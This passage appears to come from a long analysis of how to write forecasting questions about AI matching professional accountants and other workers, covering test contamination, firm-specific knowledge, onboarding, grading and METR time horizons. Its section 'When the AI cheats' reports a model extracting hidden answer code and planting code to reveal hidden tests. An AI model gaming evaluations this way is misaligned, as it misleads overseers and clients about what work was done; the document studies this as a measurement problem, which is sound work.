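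If the test is already public, testers can estimate how much memorised answers raise a model's score. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes raise their scores by training on material very close to the tests, and they advise rephrasing the questions or using similar but distinct ones. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40% of a test and can solve 60% of the other questions. It scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%. On new questions of equal difficulty it would score 60%. If it still recalls half of the memorised answers when testers rephrase the questions, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. Rephrasing would then remove only 8 of the 16 points that came from memory.

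New questions may also be harder. A tester can check by giving the old and new questions to people who have seen neither set. If their average score falls from 80% to 75% while the model's score falls from 76% to 60%, about 5 points of the model's 16-point drop are probably due to harder questions and about 11 to contamination.

Some researchers use software to write new test items. *Continual-ARC* (2026), which tests whether AI systems keep what they learn from one task to the next, uses programs that can produce a new version of any training puzzle from the first ARC test. A system would pass the new version if it had learned the puzzle's rule, but not if it had stored only the old answer.

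But a developer with the same software can make unlimited training data. To avoid this, Chollet designed ARC around puzzles that would be hard to generate automatically. He had already criticised earlier tests that used computer-generated game levels, because developers could train their systems on as many levels as they liked. Testers can use this kind of software to show that a system has learned a rule, but they can't tell how much practice it needed unless they keep the software, or at least the rules, secret.

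Close copies are less of a problem when the question is about work, because much professional work consists of them. A small shop's tax return this year looks much like last year's. If four-fifths of an accountant's returns closely resemble earlier ones, the same should be true of four-fifths of the returns in a fair test of her job. The test has to exclude answers the AI has memorised, but it can allow memorised methods, because learning them is part of the job.

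### Whether knowledge should count

One position is that a question about ability shouldn't count knowledge at all. A gifted engineer who had never studied tax law would fail an accountancy exam, but nobody would conclude that she lacked ability. Missing facts are also often easy to supply. If an AI fails because it hasn't seen this year's tax tables, someone can provide them in a minute, and a forecast of AGI shouldn't depend on whether anyone did.

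Providing a rulebook works for isolated facts but much less well for the rest of what a professional knows. An accountant who doesn't know that a rule exists won't think to look it up, and a doctor who has never heard of a disease may miss the symptom that points to it. A capable outsider with a rulebook is therefore still not on equal terms with a professional. If the test leaves out everything the outsider lacks, it measures general reasoning rather than professional ability.

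The opposite position is that knowledge is most of what makes someone a professional. A patient who chooses a surgeon who has done 2,000 operations doesn't try to separate her talent from her training. Employers also pay for finished work, however the worker learned to do it. Chollet accepts part of this argument, writing that performance on a task is a perfectly good measure of success if one only wants the system to do that task.

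The surgeon example depends on testing her on surgery. A hospital that hires her because she passed a written exam assumes she can also do things the exam didn't test. That is usually reasonable for a person who went through medical school. But a machine may have learned to pass the exam without learning the rest, the same gap Chollet found between chess players and chess programs.

Whether knowledge should count depends on what the test is for. If the test is the work itself, as in LEAP's "at least 90% of tasks", the AI should get full credit for everything it knows, however it learned it. If a few tests are used to measure a much wider ability, as in question 3479, then limits on training and practice are right in principle, even though Metaculus's versions are hard to enforce.

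A question about work still needs two safeguards. The first is to exclude systems that learned the answers to the test. An AI that had memorised the finished products for GDPval's 220 public tasks might do very well on those tasks but badly on a client's next job.

The other is to include some tasks that nobody could have prepared for, because professionals have to keep learning. If 5% of the rules in an occupation change each year, about 40% will have changed after ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A system that knew every rule on the day of its release but couldn't learn new ones would gradually become useless, unless its developer kept retraining it.

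An invented rule is a good way to test this. The question writer could draft a few pages of tax law for an imaginary country. In the year when the question opens, a sample of accountants would get the law, a day to study it and a set of accounts to prepare. If the law and the accountants' work are kept secret until an AI gets the same task, no model can have read the law beforehand. The accountants can still use their general training, as they would with a real change in the law. Unlike real tax law, the invented law doesn't go out of date.

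## Deciding whether knowledge of the employer counts

The resolution criteria must specify whether the human professional has firm-specific knowledge, and whether the AI may have it too. Much of what an accountant learns at work is of this kind, such as which supplier always bills late or which customers have a private deal with the sales director. Accountants outside the firm would not know these things, whereas an invented tax law would be equally new to every accountant.

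The distinction comes from economics. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, calls training general if it is useful in many firms, as a doctor's training at one hospital is useful at others. Training is specific if it raises a worker's productivity more at the firm that provides it than elsewhere. Learning how a new employer is organised is specific training. Much on-the-job learning is a mixture of the two.

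Becker quotes the economist Alfred Marshall on a head clerk whose departure might cost the business several times his salary, though he probably couldn't earn half that salary elsewhere. A test that compared an AI only with clerks from other firms would leave out much of this clerk's value to his employer.

### How much faster insiders are

A small experiment at METR shows how large the difference can be. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizons, which express an AI's ability as the length of task it can complete. The lengths are based on how long skilled contractors took on tasks they had never seen before. To check the results against real work, the researchers took five recent issues (requests to fix or improve software) from one of METR's own code repositories and compared how long its maintainers had taken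 with how long outside contractors took. Maintainers then graded the contractors' code as they would a colleague's.

One issue contained two separate jobs, which made six tasks, but only four have a time for both sides.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference | Contractor's score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error in a plotting program | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
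| Change the weights in a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One half of the two-part issue, slightly altered | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Write comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 60 minutes takes an incumbent about 3 to 12 minutes. But four pairs of times from one repository are very weak evidence. The smallest ratio is probably too low, because that contractor's code still needed changes before the maintainers could use it.

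Some of the gap comes from a lack of what Becker calls general training, rather than firm-specific knowledge. Contractors sometimes had to remind themselves what "bootstrapping" was, though many people outside the firm would know this common statistical method. The AI models had the opposite weakness. They had knowledge of the tools but did poorly with the codebase as a whole. Three models from 2024 made about 30 attempts at the ten-file job, and none succeeded.

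In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR now advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for somebody with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. An AI with an eight-hour time horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an established employee does in eight hours. LEAP's panelists, who expected AI to handle METR's eight-hour tasks by 2030, were forecasting something closer to a newcomer's day of work.

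### Whether the gap lasts

If incumbents are always 5 to 18 times faster, a newcomer's eight-hour task takes an incumbent between 27 and 96 minutes. But the four pairs also fit a roughly constant gap, with the contractors taking 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainers, or 80 minutes on average. If newcomers lose 80 minutes finding their way around, however long the task is, the incumbent needs 6 hours and 40 minutes for the same task.

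The fixed loss is plausible for short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of contractors on other tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took at least a quarter of the time. Their four pairs can't show what happens on long tasks, because no maintainer in them worked for more than 20 minutes.

They also had contractors try six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes. Annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. On four tasks in the shortest category, the contractors' typical time was 32.9 minutes, against an estimate of 3.9. On two tasks in the one-to-four-hour category, it was 131.6 minutes against 120. The ratio of actual to estimated time falls from about 8 to 1.1, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the code slows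 contractors proportionally less on longer tasks. However, the estimates are midpoints of wide ranges, and an engineer with a few hours' preparation knows much less about the code than an established employee.

People who expect the handicap to shrink argue that learning takes up a smaller share of a newcomer's time on a longer job. Someone with a month-long project in unfamiliar code might need an extra month to learn the code, or several months in a difficult field, but probably not 17. This holds only if the amount to learn grows more slowly than the task. An accountant can check a bank balance with one statement, but preparing next year's budget may require knowing what directors promised each other over several years.

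Samuel Albanie, commenting on METR's paper, argues that many long and valuable tasks depend heavily on context. He assumes, as a rough figure, that deep familiarity makes people ten times faster. But he expects AI to benefit from this too, because testers had not given the models the chat threads, emails, plans and meeting transcripts that staff learn from. Models read much faster than people, so he thinks they would get most of the benefit of onboarding once companies supplied this material. He calls the unused information a "context overhang" and predicts a sharp rise in time horizons when AI gets access to it.

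Albanie also opened a betting market on how soon METR's time horizon would next double, and it resolved yes after METR tested OpenAI's o3. The result does little to support his explanation. METR's tasks still required little context, so better reasoning alone could have produced the progress.

The disagreement has a large effect on forecasts. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, changing "eight hours of a newcomer's work" to "eight hours of an incumbent's work" delays the forecast date by 16 to 29 months if the 5-to-18-fold gap persists. A twofold gap would delay it by seven months, and a fixed loss of 80 minutes by less than two. Progress may have been faster since 2024, which would shorten all of these delays. Albanie asks for a study comparing the time people spend on onboarding and on the tasks that follow. Until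 someone does this for long tasks, a question writer can't convert between newcomers' and incumbents' hours with any confidence.

### Work that comes in bundles

Even a very short task can depend on months of context. Epoch AI gives the example of replying to emails. An AI can write a good email in seconds, but it can't follow up on a conversation about a project if it doesn't know what people discussed. Access to a calendar would provide some of the missing context. To provide other context, companies would have to record in-person conversations, which raises privacy and security concerns.

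Epoch AI argues more broadly that real tasks come bundled and are hard to separate. Dividing a large job into small ones adds to the problem, because whoever does each piece has to know how it fits with the rest.

A tester who divides an accountant's job into self-contained tasks also does part of the job. Almost anyone with basic training can follow the instruction "record $12,000 for March freight, because the invoice hasn't arrived". The accountant had to notice that the invoice was missing and estimate its size. If she spends three hours writing such instructions for work that would take her five hours to do herself, an AI that follows them perfectly saves her two hours at most.

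### One month's books under four clauses

A forecast question can handle firm-specific knowledge in four ways. It can compare the AI with a newcomer given the same brief, a newcomer given the same documents, a new hire given the same onboarding, or someone who has held the job for several years.

Suppose a management accountant closes a furniture maker's books each month. She checks the ledger against the bank statements, estimates costs that suppliers haven't billed yet, corrects the value of the stock and explains differences from the budget. The March accounts need 50 adjustments. Anyone competent could find 35 of them from the ledger and a good brief. Another 10 depend on contracts, emails and earlier accounts, and the last five depend on facts nobody has written down, such as the sales director's promise that a customer needn't pay a disputed bill.

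The results below are invented. Pay is $60 an hour, and the hours include any reading and onboarding.

| Human reference | Hours per person | Pay for 30 people | Person's correct adjustments | AI's correct adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, same brief | 30 | $54,000 | 32 | 34 |
| Newcomer, same documents | 40 | $72,000 | 40 | 43 |
| New hire after a month's onboarding | 185 | $333,000 | 46 | 44 |
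| Incumbent of several years | 20 | $36,000 | 49 | 44 |

The same AI wins under the first two clauses and loses under the others.

### A newcomer with the same brief

Giving the AI and the human professional the same brief measures general professional skill. This comparison is the easiest to run, because the tester can send identical files to the AI and to accountants anywhere. GDPval works this way, as does a test by DualEntry, an accounting software company, which put 101 accounting questions to AI models. According to DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*, the questions contained only the information needed for each task, and the models carried no memory from one task to the next. The best general model was 77.3% accurate, as Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports.

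Applying the clause mostly takes the accountants' time and the work of writing the brief. The clause fails when the brief supplies the part of the job that requires an insider, as the freight instruction does. It also fails when the brief leaves out so much that both sides have to guess. In either case, a win by the AI does not show that the furniture maker could do without its own accountant, who gets 49 adjustments right.

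### A newcomer with the same documents

If the AI and the human professional both get the firm's records but no written summary of what matters, the comparison also measures how well each finds the relevant facts. This comparison partly tests Albanie's argument, because the AI gets much of the information that staff use.

Real firms are reluctant to hand over such records. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) write in *The Era by Eon Benchmark* that testers can't use customers' live business data to evaluate AI agents, so the researchers built software that generates fictional companies. Each company has consistent records across simulated versions of products such as Salesforce and Slack, and the software calculates the right answers from those records.

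Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a test that comes close to the furniture example. It has 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies. Each company is frozen at the end of a month and comes with its accounts, business history, spreadsheets and accounting software. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' grading criteria on a typical attempt. For 58% of the tasks, no model produced a full solution in any of its eight attempts.

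Mercor and its accounting experts classed about seven in ten failures by the top three models as mistakes in reasoning, so missing information was not the main reason. For example, a model might notice a discrepancy early on and then leave it out of the final entry. At least in accounting, this counts against the idea that access to company records alone would give AI most of an incumbent's advantage.

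The result still doesn't show how the models compare with newcomers. The more than 40 accounting professionals who solved the tasks had also written them, so they knew things about the companies that no outsider would. A forecast question would need a separate group of accountants who were seeing the records for the first time.

The clause also has to limit how long each side has with the documents. At 250 words a minute, a person would take more than 600 hours to read an archive of 10 million words, while an AI could search all of it in far less time. That advantage should count, because an employer would benefit from it.

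A more serious weakness of fictional companies is that when a tester calculates every answer from the records, the test leaves out facts that exist only in people's heads. Penrose Labs, an AI research group, instead used a year of a real software company's financial data, with a human accountant's work as the baseline (Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes the test). A real company's records have genuine gaps, but one company is a small sample. A tester can also keep a few facts out of a fictional company's files and let both the AI and the human professional learn them by questioning a simulated sales director.

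### A new hire after equal onboarding

Under this clause, the AI and the new hire both join the firm, practice closing the monthly books with feedback, and then close the books for a month neither has seen. This tests learning on the job as well as accounting. The firm should give both the same number of practice months and the same access to colleagues. Equal calendar time would be a looser standard, because an AI could work through years of old accounts while the new hire finished one month.

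A month is a reasonable minimum for learning an employer's context. Kwa and colleagues say new hires begin to be useful after about a month, though full onboarding can take more than a year. They suggest that an AI able to do month-long tasks could perhaps acquire context as an employee does.

An AI system can learn at work without developers retraining its model. *From Skills to Talent* (2026) describes agents that add to a log after each task and keep a list of working principles, which they revise after feedback from a simulated chief executive. The underlying model stays the same. The clause should allow notes like these, since human trainees take notes too.

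Tests of such learning have found weaknesses. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) placed AI agents in a simulated office as interns and left essential facts, such as passwords and spoken instructions, out of the task descriptions, so the agents had to search files or ask simulated colleagues. The best model tested, GLM-5, completed 45% of the tasks, and agents were especially weak at exploring and at learning from earlier tasks. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), which has agents manage a simulated company's finances, one model went 17 months without closing the books while it kept running cash-flow forecasts that confirmed its existing plan. Newer models may do better, but a test of one isolated month wouldn't reveal such a failure.

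Onboarding can also succeed or fail by luck. In *AutoOnboarder*, Arora and Liu (2026) had one AI train another to fill in insurance forms for genetic tests and to stop when a patient's record contained an error. They gave the trainer 20 practice cases and kept another 180 for the test. They ran the whole onboarding three times with the same cases, and the trained agents scored 0.32, 0.50 and 0.20 out of 1. Retesting the same agent changed its score by less than 0.02.

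A judge who saw only the second onboarding would rate the AI much higher than one who saw only the third. The three scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, so reducing the standard error of the average to 0.03 would take about 25 separate onboardings. The 0.15 is itself a rough estimate because it comes from only three scores. But the criteria should certainly require several onboardings and use the average score.

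The trainer in Arora and Liu's experiment could also rewrite the agent's harness or replace its model. No firm can do anything like that to a human trainee. A fair clause would keep the model and harness fixed once onboarding begins, and let the AI change only its own notes.

The main drawback is the expense. The $333,000 in the table doesn't include the time colleagues spend teaching, and the new hires would have to be spread over many firms. Even with equal access to staff, the AI may also get less help, because staff may tell a new colleague things over lunch that they wouldn't think to type into a chat window.

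### An incumbent of several years

The fourth clause measures whether a firm could hand an experienced employee's work to an AI. In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, the blogger tuesdaybornwhale argues that this is the comparison that matters for automating programming jobs, since most software development depends on context. METR made its comparison fairer by choosing tasks that need little context, but tuesdaybornwhale thinks this removes the part of the job where people have an advantage.

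To run the test, a group of firms could have the AI and their own accountants close the same month separately. The tester can check part of the result later, when the missing invoices arrive and the auditors review the year. For the rest, the tester needs graders who know the firm. In METR's repository experiment, maintainers' scores for the same work correlated with each other at 0.88 to 0.91, while contractors' scores correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. But an insider may recognise a colleague's work, which makes blind grading difficult.

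Wages add little to the cost of the test because the incumbents are doing their normal jobs. Most of the cost comes from recruiting firms and protecting their data. Most firms of this size have only one or two people who know the books well, so testing 30 incumbents could take 30 firms. Each incumbent would be doing a different firm's accounts, so "90th percentile incumbent" would have no clear meaning. A better measure is how often the AI does at least as well as each firm's incumbent on that firm's accounts.

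The clause can easily become a test of access. An AI that starts on the day of the test may lose to an employee who has been there for five years because it wasn't given the firm's files. Giving the AI five years at the firm too would delay resolution by that long, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then. A practical compromise is to let the AI read all the firm's records and spend up to three months working there before the test.

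The choice also changes LEAP's cost limit, which is five times the cost of human labour. At $60 an hour, the AI could cost up to $12,000 if compared with the newcomer, whose 40 hours cost $2,400, but only $6,000 if compared with the incumbent, whose 20 hours cost $1,200. Becker's theory predicts that firms pay people with specific training more than they could earn elsewhere. That would raise the incumbent's figure somewhat, but her shorter working time lowers it by more.

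For a question about professional ability, the shared-documents clause is the best choice, because other testers can repeat it and the AI gains no advantage from an overly helpful brief. Equal onboarding is worth the extra effort when the question is about generality or filling vacancies. A question about replacing existing staff needs to compare the AI with the incumbent.

LEAP's phrase "professional human employee" seems to mean someone who already works at the firm, but could also mean anyone employed in the profession. Two panelists who read the phrase differently could agree on every figure in the furniture example and still disagree about whether the AI had outperformed the accountant.

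## Defining success and setting the reliability threshold

A forecast question must specify who judges success before it specifies how often the AI must succeed, because different judges can reach different verdicts on the same work. In the furniture maker's March accounts, the AI got 44 of the 50 adjustments right. An automatic check might fail it because the final profit differs from the answer key by $900. An accountant might pass it because the six errors are small, while the finance director might send it back because one of them concerns the firm's biggest customer.

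### Tests, graders and clients

Automatic tests cost little to run and give the same result every time, but they check only what someone has written a test for. METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured how much they miss. It used 18 issues from two large open-source software projects, which the projects' maintainers had resolved in 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the tests the human author had written for the same change. Its code passed all of those tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

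The researchers then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and found none that the project could use without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three broke formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix solutions that passed the tests, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole job.

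This was a harsh setting for the AI because both projects have strict standards, the harness was basic, and the agent got no comments to respond to. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers.

The Decoder reports that in a follow-up that included newer models, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. The AI agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR (2026) found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. If they also rejected half of the passing solutions from a model that scored 60%, that model would have produced usable code for about 30% of the issues.

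The rise from no usable solutions to half may overstate progress, because the tasks and reviewers changed along with the models. The initial result of zero also comes from only four solutions. Even if half of all test-passing solutions were usable, there would be a one in 16 chance that all four were unusable.

METR doesn't treat the rejected half as a fixed limit on AI, because a human developer would read the maintainers' comments and try again. Similarly, if the finance director queries an entry, the accountant corrects it in ten minutes, and the month's accounts don't count as a failure. The criteria should give the AI and the human professional the same number of rounds of comments, and one round is probably enough for most office work.

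Client acceptance is the hardest standard to meet and the closest to what an employer cares about. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with Scale Labs, tests AI agents on real freelance projects such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it as at least equally good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

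The Center also tried replacing the evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its results matched the human verdicts on four older models, then used it to evaluate two newer ones.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT‑5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models well but accepted far too much of the newer models' work. In one project, GPT‑5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, and delivered it with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI judges are poor at operating that kind of software. A question with a threshold of 15% would have resolved yes for both models if it had been decided by the AI judge. Question writers should allow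 AI judges only for ranking, or for work where people have recently checked the judges' verdicts on the same model.

Whether work is accepted also depends on who the client is. One Epoch AI article forecasting when AI will be able to do its author's work counts a task as complete only if the author would want to use the result. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced that none of six models had met the organisation's "employee standard" on real tasks from its own work. Standards like these are realistic, but a fussy reviewer could keep a question open for years.

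A good safeguard is to give reviewers both the AI's work and professionals' work, without telling them which is which. If they accept 85% of the professionals' work, a question that asks the AI to match professionals should require them to accept 85% of the AI's work, however strict they are.

The writer must also decide whether partial success counts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks built from large collections of emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the grading criteria but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. An AI can meet most criteria and still rarely meet all of them on the same task. For example, if each task has 20 criteria and an AI has an independent 84% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 on about 3% of tasks (0.84²⁰).

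The question writer can mark a few criteria as essential, require all of those, and set a minimum percentage for the rest. This avoids failing an AI over a minor criterion, such as the colour of a chart, without letting a good average hide a serious error, such as a payment to the wrong account.

### When the AI cheats

An AI can sometimes pass an automatic test without doing the work. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it planted code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

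| How METR counts the cheating runs | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not describe any of these figures as a robust measurement. It judged from Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, which makes the 270-hour figure hard to believe.

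Suppose an AI makes 20 attempts: nine honest successes, five honest failures and six that involve cheating. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 64% (9 out of 14) if the six attempts are left out, and 75% if they count as successes. Nobody knows how the AI would have done on those six without cheating, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. Leaving them out assumes that they were no harder than the rest, which seems unlikely if the AI cheats mostly when it is stuck. In Sol's case, excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

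If an AI cheats by exploiting a bug in a task, the best remedy is to fix the bug and run the task again. If nobody can do that, cheating should count as failure, because a client who pays for a set of accounts hasn't received them if the AI only got around the checks. A yes is reliable under this rule, though the rule might produce a no that underestimates the AI's ability. The developer can correct that by training the model to follow the task's rules.

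Cheating can be hard to distinguish from resourcefulness. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the human author's finished solution online, because the projects were public. METR excluded those runs, which was right for a test of programming, but a programmer who found an existing fix at work would have saved time. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. The criteria should therefore require instructions that state what is off limits, and the people in the human baseline should get the same instructions.

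### Runs, tasks and occupations

"90% reliable" can mean that an AI succeeds in 90% of its attempts at one task, that it can do 90% of the tasks in an occupation, or that it qualifies in 90% of occupations. Two AIs that attempt the same 20 accounting tasks many times can have the same average success rate but very different results on the first two measures.

| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each task | 50% on all 20 | 100% on ten, 0% on ten |
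| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks it does correctly at least 90% of the time | 0 | 10 |
| Tasks it gets right at least once in five attempts | About 19 | 10 |

A firm could hand ten tasks to AI B now, but it would need someone to pick out the good attempts before it could use AI A for any task. With that person, AI A would be more useful than AI B.

Real models fall between these extremes. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of about that length.

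LEAP sets thresholds for tasks and occupations but not for repeated attempts at one task. If a question writer also requires 90% success across attempts, an AI could meet both the task and attempt thresholds while failing 19% of the time overall, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That may be acceptable, but the writer should choose it deliberately.

Metaculus question 5121 accepts a single demonstration that an AI "reliably" passes its Turing test. An AI that passes one time in five could therefore qualify on its first public demonstration, and if it fails, its developers can keep trying until it passes. A single success shows, at 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 5%. Requiring ten tests, announced in advance and with different judges, would give "reliably" some meaning.

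### Stretching a time horizon to 99%

METR's time horizons seem to offer a shortcut to high reliability, because the curve behind them gives a task length for any success rate. METR (2026) sets out the model. If t is the time a task takes a person and t₅₀ is the AI's 50% time horizon, the AI's predicted success rate is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/t₅₀)^β),

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. To turn it into a formula for other success rates:

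1. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (t₅₀/t)^β.
2. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so (t₅₀/t₈₀)^β = 4, which gives β = ln 4 / ln(t₅₀/t₈₀).
3. For any other success rate, take the logarithm of the odds, written logit p, and solve for t.

The result is

t(p) = t₅₀ × (t₈₀/t₅₀)^(logit p / ln 4).

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. Each fourfold increase in the odds of success divides the task length by 289/27, or 10.7.

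| Success rate | Odds | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7 seconds |

At 99% reliability, the formula reduces Opus 4.5's time horizon from nearly five hours to seven seconds. The drop is a useful warning against reading "five-hour time horizon" as "can do five hours of work", but the seven-second figure is too unreliable to use as a measurement. Epoch AI did a similar calculation for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was about an hour at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%. The formula gives that model 36 seconds at 99%. Taken literally, these figures mean that at 99% reliability the much weaker model could handle tasks five times as long as Opus 4.5 could, which is hard to believe.

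The formula goes wrong because two numbers determine the whole curve. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that it doesn't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% time horizon. A few failures on easy tasks also have a large effect. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the 80% time horizon almost doubled, but the 50% time horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. It fell because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks.

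Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be 188 minutes and its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes. The formula would then give a 99% horizon of 3 minutes, about 27 times the original answer. The starting figures are also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the original 50% horizon of 289 minutes runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes.

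Faulty test items are even more damaging at a 99% threshold. If 2% of the tasks are broken, a perfect AI scores 98%, and its measured 99% time horizon is zero. METR estimates that measuring 99% time horizons would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them mislabelled. Its whole suite has about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

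METR expects time horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at 50% and 80%. This is plausible and would help someone forecasting a trend, but a judge needs to know the actual time horizon on a particular date.

The formula also assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, which isn't true of all work. On the Remote Labor Index, AI agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore reports no time horizon. A question about designers or architects should instead set a success rate on named tasks.

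A question that uses METR's figures should name the task suite, the version of the analysis and the publication date. Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone, so the question "Will any model reach ten hours?" could have resolved either way. METR changed its suite in January 2026. METR (2026) says the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are so wide that a change within them could still decide how a question resolves.

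### How often professionals fail

A 99% standard may be stricter than any we set for people. Epoch AI notes that the contractors who attempted the tasks for Kwa and colleagues succeeded almost every time on tasks of about four seconds, but only about half the time on tasks of an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also succeeded about half the time on one-hour tasks, so one could conclude that it had already matched the professionals.

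Epoch AI rightly rejects this argument. Many of the contractors failed because they lacked the relevant expertise, got bored or were interrupted. Their pay also encouraged them to guess quickly or give up early and move to a task where they expected to earn more, whereas an accountant has to finish the March accounts even if April's look easier.

Such failures affect some criteria much more than others. The blog post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines an AI's time horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls to that of people. With METR's human data, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If properly motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, it is 35.9 minutes. Both success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, so a small change in either one can greatly change the task length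 at which they meet. A criterion based on this crossing point would therefore depend almost entirely on how hard the human participants tried. The estimated date of human-level performance changes much less, from early to late 2026.

Testers can reduce the problem by paying people for correct work, giving them enough time and recording why each failure happened. They should count a wrong answer submitted as finished against the profession, but not a task someone abandoned out of boredom.

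People make mistakes even when they try to avoid them. METR's March 2026 analysis mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. At that rate, an accountant who enters 600 invoices a month would make three to six mistakes. A question that requires 99.9% accuracy in data entry therefore sets a standard that accountants probably don't meet, at least before anyone checks their work.

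### Matching the error rate or the harm

The simplest fair rule is that the AI must not fail more often than the professionals do. A tester can apply it by counting failures on both sides, without estimating the harm each one causes. Its weakness is that two workers can fail equally often and do very different amounts of damage.

Suppose fixing an invoice error costs $30 if a reviewer catches it and $500 if nobody does. Per 1,000 invoices, the accountant makes 20 errors and the reviewer catches 90% of them. The AI makes 10, but its errors look more plausible, so the reviewer catches half.

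| | Errors | Caught | Missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 20 | 18 | 2 | $1,540 |
| AI, usual review | 10 | 5 | 5 | $2,650 |
| AI, closer review | 10 | 8 | 2 | $1,240 + cost of the extra review |

The AI has half the accountant's error rate but costs the firm 70% more. With closer review, it costs the firm less than the accountant if the extra checking costs less than $300, or five hours at $60 an hour.

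Checking also determines how reliable the AI has to be in the first place. Take a job that would cost $360 to give to an accountant, and ignore the cost of running the AI. If one hour of checking, at $60, always reveals whether the AI's work is right, and the accountant redoes the failures, the expected cost with the AI is $60 + (1 − p) × $360. This is below $360 whenever p is above 1/6, so an AI that succeeds 17% of the time would save money. If nobody can check the work and each failure costs $36,000, the expected cost is (1 − p) × $36,000, and the AI saves money only if p is above 99%. (This assumes that the accountant never fails. A real accountant's errors would lower the bar.)

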